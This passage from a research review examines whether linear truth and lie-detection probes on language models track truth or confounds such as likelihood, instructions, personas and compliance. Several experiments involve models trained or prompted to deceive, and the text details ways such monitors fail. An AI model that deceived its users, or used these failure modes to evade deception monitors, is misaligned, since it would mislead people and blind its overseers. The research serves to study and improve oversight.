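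The probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. The probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negations, a nearly complete reversal. In the middle layers, the reversal disappeared and the same kind of probe transferred well to negations.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of it and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more. The reversal is confined to layers where s is the longer of the two, as the worked example requires. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how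 it encodes truth.

They also describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, a surface feature. But a probe that detected only polarity could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones, and the early probes do so almost perfectly. By layer 4, the activations must already carry some information about whether the city and the country belong together, but they seem to lack the effect of the "not".

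### Is the fault in the probe or in the model?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis. They argue that the probing method is fine and that weaker models don't encode truth in the same way for a statement and its negation. For each of six topics, they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same statements, which kept the facts constant.

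The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four types of probe performed almost equally well. If the probing method caused the failures, the four types would probably differ more.

Bao and colleagues set a low bar for success, though, counting any AUROC above 0.5. In the two-direction account, that requires only that g is longer than s, so a probe can pass while a good part of its score still comes from the component that flips.

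They also tested only one layer of each model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. Passing on four of six topics is roughly the expected result at such a layer, and the same model might pass on all six a few layers later, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that a model lacks a consistent truth direction.

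Depth probably doesn't fully explain the reversals either. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30b, all near the end of the model, where the general direction should dominate. Most of their probes trained on affirmative statements still scored below chance on negations. They read the activations at the last word instead of the full stop, but their initial checks suggested that this mattered little. LLaMA 30b is older than any model Bao and colleagues tested, so the probes' failure on it fits their claim that the model matters. A fair test of that claim would require running the negation experiment at every layer of both weak and strong models.

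### Transfer to "and" and "or"

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements and tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". With Llama-3.1-8B, every probe scored above 0.5 on both kinds of pair, but scores were lower for "or" on three of the six topics. The more capable Llama models again did better. Bao and colleagues reason that the model must judge both parts, interpret the connecting word and work out whether the whole statement is true.

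The test doesn't require all of that. Suppose a probe's score is the number of true parts in a two-part statement. True "and" statements score 2, and false ones score 1 or 0. True "or" statements score 2 or 1, and false ones score 0. The probe therefore gets a perfect AUROC of 1 on each test set, although its score doesn't depend on which word joins the parts. Testing both kinds together would expose such a probe, because a statement with one true part scores 1 whether it is joined by "and", which makes it false, or by "or", which makes it true.

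Counting statements are harder to judge by adding up their true parts, because the answer depends on whether the tally matches the stated number. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. So the model's activations did carry information about which of the longer statements were true, but mostly not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones.

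## Do truth probes track how likely a statement is to be made?

The probes that reversed on negated sentences behaved as though the "not" weren't there. A probe that tracked only how likely a sentence is would do much the same. A language model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is in". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that LLaMA-2-70B still ranks "France" above all other countries after "The city of Paris is not in", even though "France" makes that sentence false.

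Likelihood is a more worrying confound than most because language models are trained to predict text, so their activations contain a lot of information about which words are probable.

### Likely, frequent, believed or familiar

The likelihood of a statement is the probability that a model assigns to its exact words. The model computes it one token at a time:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

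The product shrinks with every extra token, so researchers often average the logarithms of the factors instead. Perplexity is e raised to minus that average, so unlikely text has high perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

A statement's likelihood is related to its truth, its frequency in the training text and how widely it is believed, but it isn't the same as any of these. A model can give a high probability to a sentence that never occurred in its training text. "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true and nobody doubts it, but people rarely have a reason to write it. A typo makes a sentence less likely without making it less true or less widely believed. A popular misconception is false but may be frequent, likely and widely believed.

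*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) studies a separate property, familiarity, which it defines as the chance that related claims or names appeared in a model's training data. It compares statements about well-known fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, with statements about unfamiliar invented ones, such as "Norminsk". Neither kind of statement is true of the real world. When a prompt presented the unfamiliar statements as true, models often stopped accepting more than half of the real truths they had accepted before. Presenting the familiar fiction as true generally had a smaller effect.

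Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that a truth probe could depend on, including "true and commonly believed", "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia" and "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe for any of them would have scored well on the original datasets.

### One right answer and many wrong ones

A true statement can be more likely than any one false alternative even if the training text is wrong half the time. Suppose half of all texts answer a question correctly, and the other half are divided equally among ten different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 5%, so the correct answer is ten times as likely as any one error.

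Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured how much this matters. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a random error. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution was likelier per token than that error in 87.4% of pairs. But when Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred, the correct solution held only 59.0% of the total, against 50% for a model that copied frequencies. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, its share was 48.8%, so the model had no preference for the truth. (One other single-rule corruption did give the correct solution a small advantage, for reasons he could not identify.)

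Most datasets for truth probes are prone to the same effect. They pair a true statement, such as one naming a city's country, with a false one picked from many possibilities. Truth and likelihood will then be correlated even if the model has no general preference for true text.

### Setting likelihood against truth

Marks and Tegmark built datasets of simple statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers to separate a statement's truth from how likely it is to be made. They ran their experiments on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They also controlled for the frequency of single words. For each false statement about a city, they picked a country at random, with probability proportional to how often it appeared in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than one ending in a less common name.

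Negation did most of the work. For four of the datasets, they report the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it. These correlations make it possible to estimate how a probe that read nothing but likelihood would score. If the log probabilities are normally distributed, with equal spread among true and false statements, and half the statements are true, a correlation of r implies:

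AUROC = Φ(√2 · r / √(1 − r²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability | Estimated AUROC for a probe that reads only likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of … is in …" | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| "The Spanish word … means …" | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| "The city of … is not in …" | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| "The Spanish word … does not mean …" | −0.89 | 0.003 |

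The top two rows show that a good score on affirmative statements is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth. Marks and Tegmark found that in the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers transferred well to Spanish vocabulary, with more than 95% accuracy. Using likelihood alone would be even more accurate on the same test.

A further control approached the problem from the other side. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages that had nothing to do with factual claims, and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. They trained probes to tell the two endings apart, then tested them on truth. These probes were accurate on the Spanish vocabulary, where likely statements are true, but did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false. (Pushing activations along one such likelihood direction could nevertheless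 change whether the model called a statement true.)

The control shows that a direction for likely text isn't a truth direction, but a truth probe could still respond to likelihood. The 100th most likely token often produces an odd or ungrammatical ending, whereas "Baghdad is in China" is fluent, so the two kinds of data may be improbable in different ways. The better test is to apply a probe trained on truth to the negated statements. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise*, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* reports that truth probes on LLaMA-2-70B often did well on these statements, which a probe that tracked only likelihood could not do.

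Adding negated city statements to the affirmative training data did improve transfer, though, mostly because the probes did better on negated Spanish vocabulary, the dataset where truth and likelihood conflict most. Marks and Tegmark suggest that training on affirmative statements alone had led the probes to pick up a feature they call "close association", which links Paris with France whatever the sentence claims about them. Likelihood and association predict nearly the same results on these datasets, and either could be the polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues describe. The negation test can therefore show that a probe relied on one of the two without showing which.

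### How predicting text could produce a truth signal

Bao and colleagues tested whether the signal their probes detect comes from training. The probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. But a model also learns from training how likely statements are, so this control can't distinguish a truth signal from a likelihood signal. The result raises the question of why a model trained only to predict text would develop anything like a truth signal.

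In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) assume that true statements tend to appear near true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the earth is flat. A model that can detect whether the first claim is false can therefore predict the second more accurately.

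Their toy data simplify this to four-token sequences: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and its attribute ("France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo"). Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct, and otherwise both are random.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are many possible attributes. A model that has memorised the correct attributes but ignores the first pair will always give the second correct attribute a probability of about 0.8, and spread the other 0.2 over the rest. A model that checks the first pair can do better in both cases. If the first pair is correct, it can raise 0.8 to about 1, which saves log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits. If the first pair is wrong, it can spread its whole probability over the attributes instead of a fifth of it, which saves log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The average saving is:

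0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits

In general, the saving is the entropy of ρ, which is largest (1 bit) when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0.99, the saving is only about 0.08 bits, but that is still enough to affect training.

The simplest version of the network compares the subject and attribute to see whether they match. When it processes a subject, it adds a vector for the attribute it has memorised and subtracts one for the subject itself. When it processes an attribute, it adds a vector for the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts one for the attribute. These vectors largely cancel if the subject and attribute match, but leave a long vector if they don't.

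A linear probe can't detect this difference yet, because the leftovers point in a different direction for every mismatch. The next step, normalisation, divides each vector by its length. In a simplified example, every activation has a component of 1 in some fixed direction, and a false pair adds a leftover of length 2 at right angles to it. The true activation has a length of 1, so its fixed component stays at 1. The false one has a length of √5, so its fixed component falls to about 0.45. A threshold between 0.45 and 1 then separates true from false. The same rescaling makes the network's next prediction more confident after a true pair than after a false one, which lowers the training loss.

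When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parts of a one-layer network with ρ at 0.99, it memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident in the memorised attribute when the first pair was wrong. Small transformers trained on simple factual sentences, one type of fact at a time, went through the same two stages.

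So text prediction is enough to produce a linear truth signal, without labels or telltale differences in style. But "true" in the toy model means "the attribute that usually follows this subject". Truth and likelihood coincide exactly for the first pair, and a common falsehood would count as true. The toy model shows how a signal could arise, but not that it would track truth rather than likelihood.

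The evidence that large models work this way is weaker. Llama-3-8B gave correct answers a probability about 4.5 times lower after false sentences than after true ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but a model that simply continued the pattern of its prompt would also do this. As evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues use news articles in which annotators labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels describe events, so an article that correctly reports a cancelled meeting can contain a "certain-false" event without making a false statement. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility among others and think real models are unlikely to use exactly the same one.

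### Typos and Yoda's word order

If a model's truth signal didn't depend on wording, it would remain intact when a statement was rephrased in an unlikely way. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten models in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They added typos or stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated them into French and Spanish, or negated them. They trained new probes on each altered version and tested them on held-out statements altered in the same way, so a poor score couldn't result from testing a probe on a kind of statement it wasn't trained on, as it could in the negation experiments.

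Before the simple true and false statements were altered, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as the alterations raised the average perplexity, whether the method was a linear probe, a small neural network or prompting the model to say if a statement was true. The standardised slope of AUROC against perplexity was −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B but only −0.07 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, so larger models aren't necessarily more robust. To check that perplexity was a fair measure of unfamiliar wording, Haller and colleagues compared it with counts of word sequences in the public training data of the OLMo models, and the two agreed closely.

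Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is tied to superficial resemblance to their training text. The experiment supports a dependence on wording, but it doesn't show that the probes track likelihood. A typo makes both the true and the false version of a statement less likely. It may also stop the model from recognising a city's name, in which case the information is actually lost. Attributing the fall in AUROC to likelihood would require showing that the gap in likelihood between true and false statements shrinks too, and average perplexity doesn't measure that gap.

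Two of the alterations also break the pattern. Translation hardly changed perplexity but reduced the AUROC more than its perplexity would predict. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC. The negation result fits the account with two truth directions, since a probe trained on negated statements can find the direction that separates them. It also suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed because of how they were trained, not because the model no longer represented the truth of negated sentences.

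### When the probe and the output disagree

A probe that merely copied the model's output probabilities would always agree with them. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the two on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). They took one answer from the probabilities that the model gave to the possible replies, and another from a linear probe on its last layer. They also tried a weighted average of both. The results for GPT-J were:

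| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues found few cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, so the probe's advantage doesn't prove that the model knew the answer and said something else. Only the CREAK dataset had a substantial number of these cases, and the probe also made many errors there. Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the output was uncertain. The probe's confidence also matched its accuracy better than the output's did. Each method did well on some questions where the other was unsure, which is why averaging the two could help.

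The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from many labelled examples, while the model got a single style of prompt and no training on the task. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of data, its outputs were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe kept a 1.7-point lead on BoolQ. An output accuracy of 50% on CREAK is probably due as much to the prompt as to the model.

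In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding comparison on three newer models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They then compared how often a linear probe and three scores based on output probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The three scores were the likelihood of the answer, the same likelihood adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true. The probe beat the best of these scores by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

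Some of their questions come close to a natural test of the likelihood confound. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer the model did produce. The correct answer must have been very unlikely, so a probe that tracked likelihood would have ranked it near the bottom. However, the model was wrong in all 1,000 attempts on 56% of the questions, and on most of those the probe also failed to rank the correct answer first.

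Like probes and likelihoods, a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can diverge. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes work in which a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while calibrated token probabilities did track correctness. So even where likelihood is a poor substitute for truth, it can be a better guide to it than the model's stated confidence.

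### Which probes follow likelihood

Whether a truth probe tracks likelihood depends mostly on its training data. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text do track it. The evidence is ambiguous for probes trained only on affirmative statements, because likelihood, close association and the polarity-sensitive direction would each explain their reversals on negations about equally well.

Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements have been the best at tracking truth rather than likelihood. Von Klinski and colleagues used misleading examples in the prompt to make false answers likelier than true ones. Two probes trained on both kinds of statement still had AUROCs of 0.982 and 1.000, while one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell to 0.399. That score is below chance (0.5), so the probe probably tracked likelihood to some extent, but a probe that tracked only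 likelihood would have scored much closer to 0.

Common belief is harder to rule out than likelihood. *How well do truth probes generalise* tested about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting but false answers. By the author's measure, 94.6% of the probes that transferred well to other datasets tracked more than likelihood. In the discussion, the author and a *Geometry of Truth* co-author agreed that comparing truth with likelihood doesn't separate truth from what people think is true, and the author doubted that TruthfulQA separates them either.

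*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separates falsehoods people believed in a past era from claims that were false even by that era's standards. Its direction was nearly at right angles to a truth probe's, which is some evidence that the truth probe wasn't simply tracking whether people had once found a claim believable. The result doesn't rule out that truth probes track what nearly everyone believes today, because the people who label the training statements share those beliefs.

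## Do probes read the instruction, the persona or the training labels?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels, so the beliefs of human labellers can't bias its training. CCS requires opposite outputs for "yes" and "no", but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no property of a question can meet this requirement, so it hardly narrows the search.

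To prove this, let h be 1 if a question has any such property, such as mentioning a dog, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs h for the "yes" answer and 1 − h for the "no" answer. The two outputs always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero. Normalisation can't prevent this, because it removes differences that are the same in every pair, and this one changes from question to question.

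The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that such a probe can be linear. That depends on which properties stand out in the activations.

### What a method without labels picks out

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. After each review they added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, then made two versions of the text, one ending with each possible answer. CCS predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. So did two simpler methods, one that finds the direction along which the activations vary most and one that sorts the activations into two clusters. Logistic regression trained with labels could still recover the sentiment.

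The probes may not have found an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe that detected whether the answer at the end of each prompt matched Alice's word would give the same result. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, which makes the matching word more likely. Any of these readings counts against a method meant to find knowledge.

In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, while the rest predicted the correct ones. The probes had the same training data and loss, and differed only in their random starting weights.

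The problem persists in methods newer than CCS. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested such methods on claims that differ in both political leaning and factual correctness. Even when the prompt specified factual correctness, all but one of the methods produced labels that agreed more with political leaning than with correctness.

### One probe with two names

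Labels would have ruled out Alice's opinion, because it was unrelated to the sentiment of the reviews. But they can't rule out a variable that agrees with the truth in every training case. Jayabahu built a game to isolate this problem. In it, a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite.

In the main version, the system prompt contains the bit, and the user asks the model to report it in a code such as "L for 0, K for 1". Jayabahu changed the letters on every trial so that a probe couldn't learn to read the letter instead of the answer.

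Let t be the true bit and a the answer that the task prescribes. On ally trials, a = t. If a researcher trains one probe for the truth and another for the prescribed answer on these trials, both receive the same activations and labels. The two probes therefore have the same weights and scores, and the data can't show whether they track the truth or the prescribed answer.

On rival trials, a = 1 − t. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with a true bit of 1, and s₀ its score on one with a true bit of 0. As a truth probe, it has an AUROC of:

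P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

To evaluate the same scores against the prescribed answer, we have to count the trials with a = 1 as the positive cases. These are exactly the trials with t = 0, so the AUROC is:

P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₀ = s₁)

The two expressions together cover every outcome once, so they add up to 1. For example, suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.1 and 0.3, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.2 and 0.9. There are four ways to pair a trial from the first group with one from the second, and the trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in one of them. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

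This holds for any scores, including random ones, so it is not evidence of what a particular probe reads. But it means that an AUROC of 0.006 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

### Adding rival trials to the training data

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave a false answer on every rival trial. The 0.006 is the last-layer average over three of these training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three runs.

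The mixed probes also had more training data, 700 trials against about 350. But the true bit and the prescribed answer never differ in ally trials, however many are added, so the amount of data alone seems unlikely to explain the rise from 0.006 to 1.000.

A perfect score on rival trials is also less impressive than it sounds, because reversing the ally-trained probe would give 0.994. The mixed probe should do better than the reversed one on ally trials, because it was trained to classify both kinds correctly. But Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so the experiment doesn't confirm this.

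The bigger limitation is that the prompt states the bit. The mixed probe could read it perfectly by layer 4 of 42, which suggests that it may have found a copy of the prompt rather than something the model had worked out. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit from two quantities and a rule, such as "1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q". In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, mixed probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is good evidence against copying in this version. But Jayabahu could not get any model to deceive reliably when it had to infer the bit, so he has not reproduced the contrast there.

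He also applied directions learned from stated bits to inferred bits without retraining. On one model the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although new probes trained on the inferred bits reached 1.000. Mixed training therefore separated truth from the prescribed answer in one game, but it didn't produce a general truth probe.

### When the ally-trained probe does not reverse

The argument doesn't determine which variable a probe will follow on rival trials, and some ally-trained probes followed the truth. Two models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and ally-trained probes on these models had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. When Jayabahu trained one of the two, Llama-3.1-8B, with different settings so that it lied reliably, the probe had an AUROC of 0.056.

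These results would make sense if the probes read a mixture of the true bit and the answer the model is about to give. In a model with a fixed reply for rivals, the coming answer doesn't vary, so only the true bit is left. In a model that lies reliably, the coming answer is the opposite of the true bit and pushes the probe's output toward the wrong value. The depth of the reversal also fits this explanation, because ally-trained probes in the Gemma model worked through layer 16 and collapsed between roughly layers 24 and 29, where one would expect the activations to reflect the coming answer more strongly. Jayabahu did not test this explanation directly, and when the model makes no mistakes, his results can't separate the answer it gives from the one the task prescribes.

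Changing the wording of the instructions in a probe's training prompts can reverse how it ranks true and false statements. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions for dealing with rivals. For one wording, he compared a probe trained on ally trials with that wording to a probe trained on ally trials with a reference wording. Both were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986. Anyone who retrains a probe for each prompt or each version of a model could easily mistake such a difference for a change in the model.

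### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Many lie detectors are instead trained to tell which instruction the model was given. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe, which comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The researcher inserts the same factual statement as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell the two cases apart, and it can't use the truth of the statement because that is the same in both. The researcher also leaves out the last five tokens.

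So the label records an instruction. How well it stands in for lying depends on whether the model obeys. Suppose each instruction appears equally often, and the model lies at a rate of d₁ after the honest instruction and d₂ after the deceptive one. The labels "told to deceive" and "lied" then agree at a rate of:

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

A model that always obeys never lies after the honest instruction (d₁ = 0) and always lies after the deceptive one (d₂ = 1), so the labels always agree and the data can't separate them. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of the relevant trials after the honest instruction and 68.8% after the deceptive one, which gives an agreement of 78.5%.

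Jayabahu also inserted replies that gave no value for the bit, so none of them could be a lie. A probe could still tell the two instructions apart, so its success here had nothing to do with lying. Its AUROC was at least 0.989, or 0.66 to 0.95 when the test used new wordings and new trials.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance on other deception datasets, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The result was almost the same on Llama 3.3 70B, where the instructions explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive.

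The numbers do show that the instructions matter far more than the facts. Intent is harder to establish, because a probe could also use the wording of an instruction, the role it describes or the kind of reply it calls for. (The shares also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers.)

One of Natarajan and colleagues' own examples counts against interpreting the probe in terms of intent. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe with the standard instructions flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that it may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which is how an ally-trained probe behaves on rival trials.

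On a dataset of such cases, where prompts pressure the model to misstate facts it knows, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374. A pair of instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697. The researchers chose the pair for its results on this dataset, but they usually chose it again when they selected on one half and tested on the other, so luck probably doesn't explain much of the improvement.

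### Fifteen people who are wrong about the world

Playing a role can also change what counts as a sincere answer. A flat-earther who says the earth is flat isn't lying, but a model that says so in character still tells its user something false. Von Klinski and colleagues tested how probes score such answers.

The researchers used 15 personas, each set by a short system prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Five exist in the real world (such as an astrologer), five are fictional (such as a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation) and five are historical (such as a medieval physician). Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, answered 1,486 questions twice each, once as the default assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 responses. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character. They call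 an answer a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, whether or not the assistant's answer reflects a belief of the model's own.

They then evaluated eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. On Llama, most had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer came after the assistant's prompt and every false one after a persona's prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting which prompt was used.

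To make the test fairer, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the persona's prompt. For example, the model appears to say, as a conspiracy theorist, either that the moon landing was real or that the government filmed it on a Hollywood set. The label can no longer be inferred from the prompt alone. The score of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe by Cooney and colleagues, which uses activations from the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" after each answer, fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

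Half of the answers in this test are ones the model would not have given after that prompt, which alone might make a probe fail. As a control, the researchers put both answers after the assistant's prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. The earlier and new probes together averaged an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the persona's prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991. Unnatural text alone therefore can't explain the failures, which depend on whether the unnatural answer is the true one or the false one.

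The results of *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* at first seem to conflict with those above. The paper compares probe scores for falsehoods that a historical figure would have believed with scores for other falsehoods on the same topics. The average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05. A system prompt also had little effect overall, although for all 15 historical personas it lowered the scores of the believed falsehoods less than it lowered the scores of the other falsehoods.

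The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The role-play experiment used a probe trained on plain true and false statements, and von Klinski and colleagues found that the shared persona hardly affected one probe of this type on the same model (0.899 before and 0.885 after). The role-play experiment also put its statements in the user's message, so the model was reading the claims rather than making them. The role-play researchers acknowledge that the probe may track something related to belief, such as coherence or likelihood.

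More thorough changes to a model did raise the scores. Training a character's outlook as well as its answers raised them by 0.124. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised scores by 0.28 for falsehoods about historical atrocities and for statements endorsing the perpetrators.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

When a model is prompted to play a flat-earther, a true answer is unlikely, disagrees with the persona and disobeys the prompt. The shared-persona test can't show which of these caused a probe's errors, so von Klinski and colleagues tested each separately on Llama and the two Gemma models.

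The likelihood test is a quiz that awards points for false answers. After 16 rounds, most of which the model appears to have answered falsely, the false answer to the next question is always more likely than the true one.

In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone with a private false belief. Nora, for example, thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt allows her reply to agree or disagree with this view. The probe has to rank "42" above "13". Neither answer disobeys the prompt, so compliance can't affect the ranking.

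In the compliance test, the prompt requires a number in square brackets and the question is "What is 7+6?" The correct answer is written as (13), which breaks the instruction, and the incorrect answer as [11], which follows it. For other questions the prompt requires round brackets, so a probe can't succeed by always scoring one bracket shape higher.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B include the "Did you lie?" probe and the one trained on instructions. The Marks/Bürger lie probe was trained on true and false statements, affirmative and negated, that the model gives when asked to state a fact. Cundy and Gleave's DolusChat probe was trained on truthful and dishonest replies to each prompt.

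| Probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger lie probe | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

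A probe that tracked only compliance would score 0 in the last column, and several score close to 0. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 there (0.956), and its answers on the persona-belief test were completely reversed.

The Marks/Bürger lie probe shows why one test isn't enough. An answer in the wrong brackets is both disobedient and unlikely, but this probe scored 1.000 when false answers were the more likely ones, so likelihood can't explain its drop to 0.105. An obvious explanation is that truth and compliance are confounded in its training data, because when the user asks for a fact, only a true statement obeys the request.

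That explanation is incomplete, because a version trained on bare statements, with no request, scored 0.070. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that models link falsehood with rule-breaking because their later training teaches them to be honest. Another possible explanation is that the probes respond to mistakes of any kind. Their training data contain only factual mistakes, but the correct answer in this test contains a formatting mistake, which may produce a stronger signal than an addition error.

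A probe that scores poorly on the bracket test can still work in other cases where truth and compliance conflict. The Marks/Bürger lie probe did poorly on that test but scored 0.885 on Llama with the shared persona, where the true answer breaks character. Obeying a formatting rule apparently affects a probe differently from staying in character.

The same training data can even produce opposite results on different models. The persona-belief score of the Marks/Bürger lie probe was 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. DolusChat's compliance score was 0.032, 0.989 and 0.355 on the same three models. If the training data don't separate two variables, the outcome depends on how each model happens to arrange them, and a probe that passes on one model needs testing again on the next. (The tests have only 200 to 400 answers each, and these are all very similar, which probably helps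 to push so many scores towards 0 or 1.)

### Training against the confounds

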